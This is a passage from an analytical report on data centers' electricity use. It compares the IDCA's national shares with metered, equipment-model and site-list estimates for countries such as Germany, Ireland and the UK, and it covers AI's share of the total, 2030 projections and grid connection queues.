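Gartner also puts worldwide "power demand" from data centers at 104 GW in 2025. This is far above the IDCA's 67.7 GW, even though Gartner's estimate of electricity use is lower than the IDCA's. The 104 GW must be closer to capacity than to average use, because a constant draw of 104 GW would be 911 TWh a year, twice Gartner's own total. If it is capacity, the load factor is 49%, the same as the IEA's figures for capacity and use imply.

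The IEA's total could be too low. Gröger and Behrens (2026), in *The Regional Climate Divide of Data Centers*, call it a lower bound because it adds up known equipment. This is the Öko-Institut study, commissioned by Greenpeace, that put US data centers at 247 TWh. The institute's previous study used a top-down method and projected 651 TWh for 2025, above even the IDCA's figure.

Gröger and Behrens scaled their new estimates to match the IEA's world total, so those estimates can't be used to check it. The scaling also makes their US figure weaker evidence, because it would assign too much electricity to the US if their list of sites covers the US better than other countries.

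They mistakenly describe 485 TWh as about 4% of the world's electricity. That would put world consumption at about 12,000 TWh, less than the US and China use together. The IDCA's percentages are based on a world total of 29,700 TWh, of which 485 TWh is 1.6%.

### Germany

The IDCA puts the electricity use of German data centers at 5.5 GW, or 48 TWh a year, which is 9.5% of the country's electricity. The main German estimate is less than half of that 48 TWh. *Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (2025), a study by the Borderstep Institute in Berlin for Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, estimates that the country's data centers used 21.3 TWh in 2025.

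Borderstep uses an equipment model much like Berkeley Lab's, starting from data on server sales. The German federal government's data center strategy, *Rechenzentrumsstrategie* (2026), gives about 21 TWh, or 4% of gross electricity consumption. This figure relies on Borderstep's work, so it is not an independent estimate. The strategy calls Borderstep's estimate of capacity the most comprehensive available and therefore the most reliable. Gröger and Behrens cite other recent estimates of 22 to 26 TWh. The top of that range is about 5% of the national total that the IDCA seems to have used.

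German computing capacity is too small for the IDCA's figure to be right. Borderstep puts the capacity of all the computing equipment at 2.98 GW and the average PUE at 1.43. If every machine ran at full power all year, the total draw would be:

2.98 GW × 1.43 = 4.3 GW

The IDCA's 5.5 GW is 29% more than that. In Borderstep's estimate, the computers average about 57% of their capacity.

The IDCA attributes its high German figure to small server rooms in mid-sized companies. According to Bitkom, installations below 100 kilowatts do hold 27% of German capacity, and their capacity is still growing slightly. But Borderstep's figure of 21.3 TWh already includes them. If they use electricity in proportion to their capacity, they account for 5.8 TWh. They would have to use 32.7 TWh, nearly six times as much, to raise the German total to the IDCA's figure.

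Borderstep could have underestimated small server rooms, since hardly any public information exists about companies' own data centers. But an error that large is hard to believe, because the model starts from server sales, and the sales data would have to omit the same servers.

The IDCA is right that lists of sites miss a lot. The list used by Gröger and Behrens contains only 1.4 GW of computing capacity in Germany and gives 10.7 TWh. They conclude that it covers about half of the country's installations. Comparing the IDCA only with such a list would make the IDCA's explanation seem more convincing than it is.

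The IDCA may have used planned capacity instead. Bitkom reports that publicly announced projects in Germany total almost 5.5 GW, which matches the IDCA's figure. This could be a coincidence, but mistaking planned capacity for current use would be similar to the likely error in the UK figure.

### China

The IDCA's figure for China is probably too low. Its 8.5 GW equals 74 TWh a year, or 0.8% of the country's electricity. China Daily's *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (2026) cites an industry forecast that Chinese data centers' use will nearly quadruple to 774 TWh by 2030. That implies roughly 200 TWh now, or about 2.1% of the country's electricity.

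The 200 TWh doesn't fit within the IEA's world total. The following calculation uses Smith and colleagues' figure for the US and Gröger and Behrens' figures for other countries.

| | TWh in 2025 |
|---|---|
| IEA world total | 485 |
| United States | −234 |
| Europe | −86 |
| Japan, India, Canada and Australia | −50 |
| Left for China and all other countries | 115 |

If the IEA's total and the other figures are right, China used at most about 115 TWh, or 1.2% of its electricity. If the industry report and the other figures are right instead, the world total for 2025 was at least 570 TWh. The IDCA's 593 TWh for early 2026 would then be a good estimate of the world total, even though its figure for China would be only about a third of the true one.

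Capacity figures offer some support for the higher estimate. China has 38 GW of computing capacity and the US 48 GW, according to Bitkom's *Deutschland braucht mehr Rechenzentren* (2025). At an assumed PUE of 1.4, the IDCA's 74 TWh would mean that China's computers have a load factor of only 16%, meaning they draw 16% of their capacity on average. The load factor would be 25% for 115 TWh and 43% for 200 TWh, and 43% is closer to what analysts find elsewhere. But the IDCA reports substantial unused capacity in China, so a low load factor there is believable.

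Gröger and Behrens give an even lower figure for China than the IDCA, 43 TWh, so estimates for the country differ by a factor of almost five. Their list contains only publicly known sites and missed half of Germany's capacity, so their figure is best read as a minimum. The IDCA's warning about missing data is fair, and none of these figures comes from meter readings.

### Ireland

Ireland is the strictest test of the IDCA's country figures, because its Central Statistics Office (CSO) publishes data centers' metered electricity use every year. Data centers used 7.66 TWh in 2025, or 23% of all metered electricity, but the IDCA lists Ireland among the countries "approaching" 9%.

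| | Metered use, TWh | Share of metered electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.24 | 5% |
| 2019 | 2.49 | 9% |
| 2020 | 3.03 | 11% |
| 2022 | 5.27 | 18% |
| 2024 | 6.97 | 22% |
| 2025 | 7.66 | 23% |

The CSO identifies data centers in its meter data in much the same way as the British statisticians do. If it missed a site, its share would be too low, and the IDCA's figure would be even further from the true share.

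A different denominator can't explain the IDCA's figure. For data centers' 7.66 TWh to be 9% of Ireland's electricity, the country would have to use 85 TWh a year, but its metered total is 33 TWh. The IDCA also uses "approaching" loosely, since its list includes the UK at 5.8%, but the word can't describe Ireland, which passed 9% six years ago.

The mistake also appears in the league table that Computer Weekly describes. The table puts Singapore first, with 19.5%, but Ireland's metered share is higher.

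The most likely cause of the discrepancy is old data, because the description would have been accurate in 2018 or 2019. The 2025 share came out on 7 July 2026, after the IDCA's report, but the share had already reached 21% in 2023. If the share were just under 9%, Irish data centers would use about 3 TWh a year, so the IDCA's figure is probably almost 5 TWh too low.

Ireland's metered data can also be used to check estimates based on lists of sites. Gröger and Behrens estimate that Irish data centers use 10 TWh, about 30% more than the meters recorded. They assume that computing equipment draws 67% of its capacity on average. If their capacity figures for Ireland are right, the actual average is about 51%. Electricity that data centers generate on site could explain part of the difference, because the meters don't record it.

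### Singapore, Lithuania and Switzerland

The table gives Singapore's share as 19.5%, but in its text the IDCA says only that Singapore has exceeded 9%, and groups it with the Netherlands, Germany and Switzerland. The two figures are consistent, but "exceeded 9%" is a strange way to describe a share twice that size. Press accounts seem to have followed the table. The Guardian's article, reposted on e-mc2.gr as *Datacentres using 6% of electricity supply in UK and US, research says*, singles out Singapore and Lithuania. It also gives the UK's share as 5.9% instead of 5.8%.

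The IDCA's figure of 19.5% for Singapore would be about 11 TWh a year, since the country uses roughly 57 TWh. Gröger and Behrens rank the Netherlands tenth among countries, with 9 TWh, and Singapore isn't in their top ten. Their figure for Singapore must therefore be no more than about 9 TWh, or 16%. This is only mild evidence against the IDCA's figure, because Gröger and Behrens' list could be missing some sites.

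Lithuania's share is approaching 9% in the IDCA's text but 11.1% in the table, possibly because the two figures use different denominators. Computer Weekly describes the shares in the table as percentages of electricity generated, and Lithuania imports some of its electricity. If it generated about four fifths of the electricity it used, 11.1% of generation would be 8.9% of consumption.

Gröger and Behrens's figures show only that Lithuania's data centers use less than 3% of the electricity used by all data centers in Europe, or less than 2.6 TWh. Lithuania uses about 12 TWh a year in total, so even a 20% share of the country's electricity would be consistent with these figures.

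There is better evidence for Switzerland. In a study for a programme of the Swiss energy office, Stalder, Minder and Altenburger estimate that data centers there used just under 2.1 TWh in 2024. That is about 3.7% of the roughly 57 TWh the country uses a year, whereas the IDCA puts the share above 9%. Growth since 2024 can't explain the difference, because use had risen by only 18% in five years, according to IT Reseller's *Stromverbrauch von Schweizer Rechenzentren steigt massiv an* (2026).

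Companies' own data centers cannot explain it either. Commercial providers account for only 44% of the 2.1 TWh, so the Swiss total must include a lot of computing that organisations run themselves.

### Errors in both directions

The IDCA's figures for Germany and the UK are together about 35 TWh too high. If China uses 115 TWh, the IDCA's figure for China is 41 TWh too low, which more than cancels the other two errors. A tally can therefore have a reasonable world total even when its national figures are unreliable.

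The IDCA's figure for Europe also looks too high. Its 18.5 GW is 162 TWh a year, almost twice the 86 TWh that Gröger and Behrens find. Their list misses half of Germany's capacity, but their load factor seems too high for Ireland, so the true European total could be higher or lower than their estimate. The IDCA's figure for Japan matches theirs at 15 TWh.

Figures from the other countries can also help estimate the UK's total. Gröger and Behrens estimate that UK data centers use 14 TWh. If their method overestimates the UK by as much as it does Ireland, the true figure is 10.7 TWh, or 3.6% of UK electricity. Alternatively, British commercial data centers probably used 5.7 TWh in early 2026. If they account for 44% of the total, as in Switzerland, all UK data centers use 13 TWh, or 4.3%. The commercial share is probably higher in the UK because of London's large colocation market, which would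 lower the second estimate. Both estimates are above the widely quoted 2.5% but well below 5.8%.

| Country | IDCA share | Best other estimate | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6% | 5.6% (2025) | Equipment model |
| United Kingdom | 5.8%, or 3.6% in the league table | 2.4% to 3.6% | Meter readings, plus an allowance for enterprise data centers |
| Germany | 9.5%, or 6.1% in the league table | 4% to 5% | Equipment model and other German estimates |
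| China | 0.8% | 1.2% to 2.1% | Remainder of the IEA's world total; industry report |
| Japan | 1.5% | 1.5% | List of sites |
| Ireland | "approaching" 9% | 23% | Meter readings |
| Switzerland | above 9% | 3.7% | Study for the Swiss energy office |
| Singapore | 19.5% | no more than about 16% | List of sites |
| Lithuania | 11.1%, or "approaching" 9% in the text | below about 20% | List of sites |

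## How much of the electricity goes to AI

The IDCA's 6% covers every kind of computing. The data centers that train and run AI models also store photographs, process bank payments, stream films and run payroll software. Pew Research Center points out that this mixture makes AI's exact share hard to distinguish.

### Counting servers with AI chips

Analysts therefore classify servers by their hardware rather than by the work they do. They count the servers that contain accelerators (GPUs or custom AI chips) and treat the electricity those servers use as AI's.

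This includes some electricity not used for AI. Accelerated servers also do high-performance computing, such as large scientific simulations, according to the IEA report *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer, Singh and colleagues, 2026).

The method also misses some AI, because smaller models can run on ordinary processors. Smith and colleagues partly correct for this by adding AI servers without accelerators, whose number they estimate from market data. These servers have two ordinary processors, but much more memory and better network connections than conventional servers. The researchers assume that these servers only run trained models, because most training needs accelerators. The method still leaves out AI that runs on conventional servers, such as a small model that filters spam.

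The two errors work in opposite directions, but they may not cancel out. Smith and colleagues' definition of AI includes speech recognition and translation, so AI's share of the electricity covers more than chatbots.

### AI's share of the total

Gartner expects AI-optimised servers to use 175 TWh worldwide in 2026, or 31% of data center electricity. They used 95 TWh in 2025, or 21%. It expects them to overtake conventional servers in 2027, using 258 TWh compared with 200 TWh.

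The 31% covers only the servers themselves. Gartner counts cooling and other infrastructure separately, at 195 TWh in 2026. If AI servers are responsible for this in proportion to their electricity use, AI's share rises to 47%, because conventional servers also use 195 TWh:

175 ÷ (175 + 195) = 47%

That is probably too high, since AI servers tend to be in efficient buildings. Smith and colleagues estimate an average PUE of 1.145 for US facilities that serve AI equipment, compared with 1.45 for all US data centers. At a PUE of 1.145, AI servers and their overhead would use 200 TWh, or 35% of Gartner's total.

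The IEA instead classifies whole sites as AI-focused or conventional. Spencer and colleagues define AI-focused data centers as those with large numbers of accelerated servers, and project that they will use about 465 TWh in 2030. Conventional data centers would use the other 485 TWh of the IEA's total for that year. *Key questions on energy and AI*, a slide presentation of the IEA's findings (Kauf, 2026), shows conventional data centers' electricity use growing 40% between 2025 and 2030, which implies they used about 346 TWh in 2025. Subtracting this from the 2025 world total for all data centers, also 485 TWh, leaves 139 TWh for AI-focused sites, or 29% of the total. This figure includes cooling and any conventional servers at those sites, but excludes accelerators installed elsewhere.

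The IEA's earlier report *Energy demand from AI*, from April 2025, projects that electricity use by accelerated servers will grow by 30% a year from 2024 to 2030, accounting for almost half of a 530 TWh increase in global data center use. Growth at that rate multiplies use by 4.8 in six years, so accelerated servers must have used about 65 TWh in 2024, or 16% of the global data center total.

Smith and colleagues count 30.9 million servers in the US in 2024, of which 4.2 million were accelerated. In their model, servers with custom AI chips averaged 950 watts that year, and large GPU servers drew more. If accelerated servers averaged between 1 and 1.5 kilowatts, they used 37 to 55 TWh, or 19% to 29% of US data center electricity. Smith and colleagues expect AI servers to account for 55% by 2030.

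| | What it counts | Year | TWh | Share of data center electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, world | Accelerated servers | 2024 | about 65 | 16% |
| IEA, world | Whole AI-focused sites | 2025 | about 139 | 29% |
| Gartner, world | AI-optimised servers | 2025 | 95 | 21% |
| Gartner, world | AI-optimised servers | 2026 | 175 | 31% |
| Smith and colleagues, US | Accelerated servers | 2024 | 37 to 55 | 19% to 29% |
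| Smith and colleagues, US | AI servers, with or without accelerators | 2030 | 357 | 55% |

The two IEA amounts and the US amount for 2024 are calculated as above. The estimates are reasonably consistent when compared for the same years and definitions. They are not fully independent, because the IEA and Berkeley Lab both use data from the market research firm Omdia.

To turn a share of data center electricity into a share of national electricity, one multiplies the two percentages. With Gartner's 31% and the IDCA's 6%:

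31% × 6% = 1.9% of US electricity

That is about 79 of the IDCA's 256 TWh, or 1.9% of US electricity. The share falls only to 1.6% using Spencer and colleagues' estimate that US data centers used 224 TWh in 2025, 5.3% of the country's electricity. Adding cooling and other infrastructure in proportion raises the 1.9% to 2.8%.

Gartner's 31% is a world average and may be too low for the US. By Gartner's figures, AI servers used 13% of data center electricity worldwide in 2024, below the US range of 19% to 29%. But Smith and colleagues assume that every custom AI chip goes to a US data center, which exaggerates the difference. If AI servers use 40% of US data center electricity in 2026, they use 2.4% of the country's electricity.

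### AI's part of the growth

AI accounts for a much larger share of the growth in data center electricity use than of the total. Gartner's figures for 2025 and 2026 give the following increases.

| | Increase in 2025, TWh | Increase in 2026, TWh |
|---|---|---|
| AI-optimised servers | 43 | 80 |
| Conventional servers | 2 | 2 |
| Cooling and other infrastructure | 15 | 36 |
| All data centers | 60 | 118 |

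In 2025 AI servers used 21% of data center electricity but accounted for 72% of the increase from 2024. Most of the extra cooling was presumably for AI servers too, since conventional servers used hardly any more electricity than the year before.

Electricity use by AI-focused data centers grew by 50% in 2025, while use by all data centers grew by 17%, according to the IEA. If AI-focused sites used 139 TWh in 2025, they used 93 TWh in 2024. That increase of 46 TWh is about two thirds of the roughly 70 TWh increase across all data centers worldwide.

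The IEA also uses satellites to track data centers designed specifically for AI, which gives it evidence that doesn't depend on server sales. It found that the capacity of these data centers had more than tripled in 18 months, although new sites can take years to fill.

The main disagreement is about how fast conventional computing's electricity use grows. Gartner estimates that conventional servers use only 1% to 2% more electricity each year, so AI accounts for almost all the growth. Kauf's figure of 40% over five years is about 7% a year, so conventional computing would still contribute a good deal. The two sources use different categories, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

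In the US, AI's share of the growth in data centers' electricity use seems to have been smaller at first. Berkeley Lab (2025) says data center demand more than doubled between 2017 and 2023, "largely due to the growth in AI servers", but its later figures suggest a smaller role for AI. Between 2018 and 2024, data centers' annual use rose by about 116 TWh, and accelerated servers accounted for at most 37 to 55 TWh of that, or about a third to a half. The number of servers without accelerators also grew by more than 10 million, and Smith and colleagues attribute the growth in electricity use to both kinds of server. They project that AI servers will account for about two thirds of the increase from 2024 to 2030, excluding electricity for cooling.

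Some of this growth replaces other computing. Smith and colleagues expect sales of large conventional servers with four or more processors to fall as companies move demanding work to accelerated servers. Part of that work would still have used electricity without AI chips, so removing AI would reduce the growth by less than AI's share of it.

### What companies disclose

In principle, researchers could add up the energy used by every AI task instead of using the server-type method. Companies have begun to publish figures for single requests. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours, but he did not explain how the company calculated the figure. In August 2025 Google estimated that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, including the energy for cooling and idle machines.

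According to the IEA, simple AI queries would use less than 4 TWh a year if they replaced all conventional internet searches. That is under 1% of data centers' electricity. At 0.24 watt-hours per prompt, 139 TWh would cover about 200 prompts a day for every person on Earth. People send far fewer, so most of AI's electricity must go to something else, such as training, video, longer tasks and idle servers.

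Some tasks use far more electricity than a text prompt. Spencer and colleagues compare open models, which outside researchers can run and measure themselves. A medium-sized model used about 0.05 watt-hours to generate a short text. An agent, a system that plans and carries out a task in several steps, used about 50 watt-hours, or a thousand times as much, when it ran on a model that reasons at length before answering. Both figures cover only the GPUs, and Spencer and colleagues give the agent figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

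Training's electricity use is harder to measure from outside the companies. Smith and colleagues assume, based on Omdia's estimate, that training took about 35% of AI servers' power in 2024 and will take roughly 20% in 2030. If AI servers in the US used 37 to 55 TWh in 2024, training accounted for 13 to 19 TWh of it. That range rests on an analyst's estimate of how companies divide their computing, not on a sum of reported training runs.

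The published figures aren't yet enough to calculate a national total, mainly because no one outside the companies knows how many tasks of each kind people run. The IEA notes that there are no comprehensive statistics on how often or how intensively people use AI. Figures for a median text prompt don't show how much energy video requests and agents use, and these could dominate the total. Disclosures also go out of date quickly, because the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Google's and Altman's figures are now more than a year old.

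A figure for electricity per prompt also doesn't show where the electricity was used, because a company can answer an American's question in another country or a foreigner's question in Virginia.

Large companies report their total electricity use, but those totals combine AI with everything else. Spencer and colleagues calculated that Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, and Meta together used 110 TWh for all their computing worldwide in 2024, 20% more than in 2023. For Amazon, they had to derive electricity use from data on water. The IEA has called for technology companies to disclose their energy use more systematically.

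### Britain

Britain has no comparable estimate of AI's share. In July 2025 NESO described the country's data centers as serving "mainly" traditional services such as banking, which often need to be close to London, according to DCD's *UK grid operator* (2025). NESO didn't give a percentage, and the description accompanied its estimate of 7.6 TWh for 2023.

Meter readings can't show how much of the electricity goes to AI, because they don't distinguish a bank's servers from an AI company's. If NESO's description is right, much of the 41% rise in metered use between 2020 and 2024 probably came from computing other than AI.

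Data centers probably use 2.4% to 3.6% of UK electricity. If AI servers' share of that matched Gartner's world average for 2026, they would use 0.7% to 1.1% of the country's electricity. This is an upper estimate. NESO's description suggests that the true figure is lower, unless AI sites have expanded very quickly since 2023. Even if the figure is low, British people could still use a lot of AI, because data centers abroad can answer their requests.

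## Projections to 2030

Smith and colleagues project that US data centers will use about 649 TWh in 2030 if current trends continue. That is nearly three times their estimate for 2025, and 11.8% of the electricity they expect the country to use in 2030.

The percentage also depends on a forecast of total national electricity use in 2030, which comes from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, the body that oversees grid reliability. Its figures imply that all other uses of electricity will grow by 24% between 2024 and 2030. If they grew only half as much, data centers' 649 TWh would be 13% of the total.

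### Berkeley Lab's scenarios for the US

To see which assumptions matter most, Smith and colleagues varied them separately and then combined the extremes.

| Scenario | Change from the reference case | Use in 2030, TWh | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case | | 649 | 11.8% |
| Fewer AI chips | 15% fewer installed | 578 | 10.5% |
| More custom AI chips | 15% more installed | 664 | 12.1% |
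| Shorter chip lifetime | Four years instead of five | 590 | 10.7% |
| More power for AI servers | Idle power and inference utilisation of 30% instead of 20% | 782 | 14.2% |
| All assumptions low | Lowest value of each | 521 | 9.5% |
| All assumptions high | Highest value of each | 843 | 15.3% |

The report's summary describes the custom chips as "specialized graphics chips", but the scenario covers designs such as Google's and leaves the number of GPUs unchanged.

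A shorter server lifetime lowers the estimate because the researchers hold sales constant, so fewer servers are running at any one time. They argue that companies already allow for early failures when deciding how many servers to buy. If companies instead bought extra replacements, the reduction would be smaller.

The range of 521 to 843 TWh is a stress test, and Smith and colleagues think it unlikely that every assumption would reach its extreme at once. But the true figure could fall outside the range, because they don't model technical breakthroughs, new regulation or a shortage of grid power.

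Forecasts of chip sales are uncertain too. IDC expects shipments of AI chips to grow from about 7 million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030, but buyers place orders only six months to two years ahead. IDC has cut its forecasts of 2030 shipments by as much as half but raised its revenue forecasts, because it now expects buyers to choose fewer, more powerful chips. In slides about Shehabi and colleagues' 2024 report, Smith wrote that analysts can base forecasts three to four years ahead on chip orders and construction, but that longer ones are "much more speculative".

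### Why the workload of AI servers matters most

The largest change, 133 TWh, comes from assuming that AI servers draw more power when idle and that inference servers are busier. A server's average power over a year is the average of its working and idle power, weighted by utilisation. In the reference case, AI servers draw 70% of their rated power when working and 20% when idle. Utilisation is 80% for training servers and 20% for inference servers. Training accounts for about a fifth of AI servers' power in 2030, so average utilisation is 32%. If inference servers are busier, the average rises to 40%.

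Reference case: 70% × 0.32 + 20% × 0.68 = 36% of rated power

Higher idle power and utilisation: 70% × 0.40 + 30% × 0.60 = 46% of rated power

The same servers therefore use 28% more electricity. Their annual use rises from 357 to about 461 TWh, and extra cooling and power losses account for the rest of the 133 TWh. Idle power has the larger effect because the servers have no work for most of the year. Raising it alone increases the average by 19%, compared with 11% for utilisation alone.

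This scenario has the largest effect partly because the researchers changed its inputs by half, compared with 15% or 20% in the other scenarios. The larger change is reasonable given how little anyone knows about these inputs. Their higher value for inference utilisation, 30%, is still below the 40% they assumed in 2024.

If idle power were 50% of rated power, as some experts suggested, and all other reference assumptions stayed the same, the 2030 total would be roughly 900 TWh, above the top of the published range. The projections could also be too high, since none of the scenarios has inference servers working less than in the reference case.

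US data centers could use either 649 or 782 TWh in 2030 with the same buildings, servers and 148 GW of grid connection capacity. They would use 50% of that capacity in the lower case and about 60% in the higher one, so a list of new buildings would not show which case to expect.

### Other forecasts for the US and the world

EPRI's 2026 forecast for the US ranges from about 390 to 800 TWh, according to Smith and colleagues. The IEA's forecast, published in early 2025, is about 430 TWh. The IEA uses a similar method, so Smith and colleagues attribute the gap of more than 200 TWh to different assumptions about server and chip sales.

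Forecasts with similar figures for 2030 can also start from different estimates of current use. S&P Global Energy's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* puts use at 366 TWh in 2025 and 728 TWh in 2030. Its 2030 figure is only 12% above Smith and colleagues', but its 2025 figure is 56% above theirs. S&P Global Energy expects use to double, while Smith and colleagues expect it to nearly triple. If Smith and colleagues also expected use to double, their 2030 figure would be about 465 TWh.

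The share varies widely among US states. Data centers use about a quarter of Virginia's electricity now, and EPRI expects them to use 41% to 59% by 2030, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. The share could exceed 20% in seven other states, including Arizona, Iowa and Oregon.

The IEA projected in November 2026 that data centers worldwide would use about 1,000 TWh in 2030 under governments' stated policies, roughly twice their 2025 use. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the agency expects delays in grid connections to limit growth, along with shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging (the step that joins finished chips into a working unit).

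The IEA's total is hard to reconcile with the highest national forecasts. Smith and colleagues forecast 649 TWh for the US, and a Chinese industry report forecasts 774 TWh for China. Together these come to 1,423 TWh before counting any other country, so at least one of the three figures must be badly wrong.

Grid delays may explain part of the conflict. Smith and colleagues account for limits on chip production in their chip forecasts, but they assume that buyers install and switch on what they buy. Their model would therefore count servers waiting in a warehouse for a grid connection, even though those servers use no electricity.

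### NESO's forecast for Britain

In its 2025 forecast, NESO expected British data centers to have 5.2 GW of capacity in 2030, with a range of 3.7 to 6.3 GW. It expected them to use just over 20 TWh a year, or about 7% of Britain's current demand. NESO's scenarios differ much more after 2030, ranging from 30 to 71 TWh in 2050, according to the news site BeBeez.

The 20 TWh figure predates NESO's latest edition, the *Ten Year Outlook 2026*. Before publishing that edition, NESO warned that new utilisation data could lower its energy forecast.

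The British meter readings also suggest that 20 TWh is too high. NESO's figures imply a load factor of 44%, but metered use in 2024 was 32% of the government's estimate of capacity. At 32%, 5.2 GW of capacity would use 14.6 TWh. If the statisticians missed a lot of the electricity data centers used, the true figure would be closer to NESO's.

New sites will hold the average down for some years. NESO estimates that data centers take an average of seven years to reach their full demand. If demand grows evenly over that period, a data center that connects in 2028 will reach only about 29% of its eventual demand by 2030.

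### Two government departments, two forecasts

UK government departments have made conflicting forecasts. *UK departments at odds over energy demands of AI datacentres* (Down, 2026) reported in May that the science department expected the country to need at least 6 GW of AI-capable data centers by 2030. The energy department expected the entire commercial services sector, which includes data centers, to increase its energy use by only 528 MW between 2025 and 2030. The campaign group Foxglove had uncovered the difference by asking the energy department how its climate plans allowed for AI. The department replied that it had no separate projection for data centers.

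The 6 GW figure is capacity and the 528 MW figure is average use, so the two are closer than they look. At NESO's implied load factor of 44%, 6 GW of data centers would draw 2.6 GW on average, or 23 TWh a year. The energy department's increase of 528 MW equals 4.6 TWh a year, a fifth of that. The 6 GW also includes any suitable sites that already exist, and savings elsewhere in the sector could offset some of the growth in data centers.

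The energy department's figure is small but conceivable. Metered data centers used 4.5 TWh in 2024, so they could double their use without exceeding the increase the department projects. But that would leave no room for growth in the rest of the sector, and the government's plans for AI would have to fall far short of their goals.

The science department revised its estimate of emissions from AI computing a day after the Guardian asked both departments for comment. Its original estimate was 0.025 to 0.142 million tonnes of CO2, in a document it withdrew earlier in the year after questions from Carbon Brief. The new estimate is 34 to 123 million tonnes over ten years, or 0.9% to 3.4% of the UK's projected emissions. The energy department said its modelling already allowed for data center emissions. Down reports no change to either department's electricity figures.

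### Why connection queues are poor forecasts

Connection queues, the lists of projects that have applied to connect to the grid, give much larger numbers. *Curate* (2026), a July consultation by Great Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, counts 315 data center projects totaling about 73 GW. Great Britain's total peak demand was 45 GW in 2025. If developers built all 73 GW and the data centers used an average of 44% of that capacity, they would consume about 281 TWh a year, almost as much as the whole country uses now.

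Press figures for the queue vary, partly because Ofgem's press release for the consultation gives two figures for data centers, "at least 80GWs" and around 73 GW. A newer Ofgem count, from 7 December, has 75.8 GW in 373 projects, according to *Data centre electricity requests reach 150% of UK peak demand, regulator finds* by Campbell (2026), who works for Foxglove.

The cost alone makes it implausible that every project in the queue will be built. At Ofgem's average of £9.5 million per megawatt, building them all would cost £693 billion, or about 23% of the UK's annual economic output. Ofgem compares this with the roughly $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were expected to spend on AI infrastructure worldwide in 2026.

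The queued projects are also much larger than Britain's existing data centers, which averaged 12 MW in 2025. Projects of at least 100 MW make up 93% of the queued capacity, and the 40 largest account for 31 GW.

Ofgem blames the low cost of getting and keeping a place in the queue, and the much higher value of land once it has planning permission and a grid connection. Some developers apply for several sites in case one fails. Others never intend to build a data center and need to sell only one or two sites to make a profit. Between May 2024 and August 2025, developers switched requests for projects totalling at least 9 GW from batteries to data centers.

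Many developers also compete for a small number of customers, so the same demand can appear in the queue several times. Suppose a cloud company wants one 200 MW site, and four developers each request a connection for it, hoping to win the company's business. The queue then contains 800 MW, but the company will use at most 200 MW.

NESO's *Demand Call for Input*, a survey of queued projects, found that 68% of data center projects had no customer yet. Many customers won't sign until the developer has a firm connection date, so a project without a customer isn't necessarily speculative.

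To discourage weak projects, Ofgem has proposed a deposit of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt for data centers of 40 MW or more. Developers would get it back when the site connected and lose it if they withdrew. The deposit for a 100 MW project would be at least £23.75 million. Developers would also have to show progress, for example by finding a credible customer and ordering electrical equipment.

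Connection dates are somewhat more informative than the total. Campbell quotes Ofgem as saying that 8.2 GW is on schedule to connect by 2030. Britain already has about 2.0 to 2.4 GW of data centers, so reaching NESO's 5.2 GW would take another 2.8 to 3.2 GW, a little over a third of the 8.2 GW.

US queues have the same problem. In August 2026 the governor of Texas paused new data center connections to the state's main grid pending an audit. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports a BloombergNEF estimate that the pause could delay 49.8 GW of projects. If developers built all of these projects and used half the capacity, the sites would use 218 TWh a year, nearly half of the electricity Texas uses now.

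Adding that 218 TWh to a forecast would be a mistake, but some of the projects may be real. In Smith and colleagues' reference case, the US needs about 104 GW of new connection capacity between 2024 and 2030. Long delays to real projects in Texas could therefore lower the national total, and their scenarios do not account for such delays.

Other states and utilities are introducing special terms for very large customers to weed out speculative requests. One complication, Martucci (2026) reports in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, is that many utilities earn a regulated return on what they build, which gives them less reason to question a request.

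### How an error in today's figure carries forward

A correct growth forecast still gives the wrong result if the starting figure is wrong. The table shows British data center use growing from three starting shares at 15% a year, about the rate implied by NESO's figures of 7.6 TWh for 2023 and 20 TWh for 2030. For simplicity, national electricity use stays at 300 TWh.

| Starting point | Use in 2025, TWh | Use in 2030, TWh | Share in 2030 |
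|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (meter readings, rounded) | 6.0 | 12.1 | 4.0% |
| 3% (with enterprise data centers) | 9.0 | 18.1 | 6.0% |
| 5.8% (IDCA) | 17.4 | 35.0 | 11.7% |

The highest estimate remains 2.9 times the lowest throughout, but the gap between them doubles from 11.4 to 22.9 TWh, which is more than NESO forecasts all data centers will use in 2030. Britain would not reach the IDCA's 5.8% until about 2033 if it started from 2%. If national electricity use grew by 2% a year, every share in the last column would be about a tenth lower.

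NESO's own starting point may have this problem on a smaller scale. NESO projects growth from 7.6 TWh in 2023 to 20 TWh in 2030. Applying the same growth rate to the metered 2023 figure of 4.1 TWh gives 10.8 TWh in 2030.

Whether the error grows depends on the forecasting method. If an analyst adds the expected use of new sites to today's total, the error stays at 11.4 TWh. It grows with every new site if the analyst instead multiplies future capacity by a load factor that is too high.

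A wrong starting figure also distorts the growth a forecast seems to require. British data centers would have to increase their electricity use by 27% a year to reach 20 TWh in 2030 if they used 6.0 TWh in 2025, but by less than 3% a year if they used 17.4 TWh, the IDCA's figure.

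## Whether opposition begins at 5% of national electricity

Forecasts such as Smith and colleagues' 649 TWh assume developers can build the data centers they plan, but public opposition could stop some of them. According to the IDCA, significant public and political pushback starts once data centers use 5% of the electricity on a national grid. By its figures, both the US and the UK have passed that level.

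The IDCA's overview of national figures supports this, reporting "political and societal angst" in the countries it puts above 9% (Singapore, the Netherlands, Germany and Switzerland) and in others nearing that level (Ireland, Denmark, Lithuania, Estonia and the UK). In the US, where it puts the share at 6%, it reports community pushback in several regions. In July, Roger Strukhoff, the IDCA's chief research officer, called 6% a risky threshold for developers, as Storrow reported.

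The overview doesn't compare these countries with any below 5%, so the list can't show that opposition starts at 5% rather than 2%, or that it depends on the share at all.

### The 6.25% model

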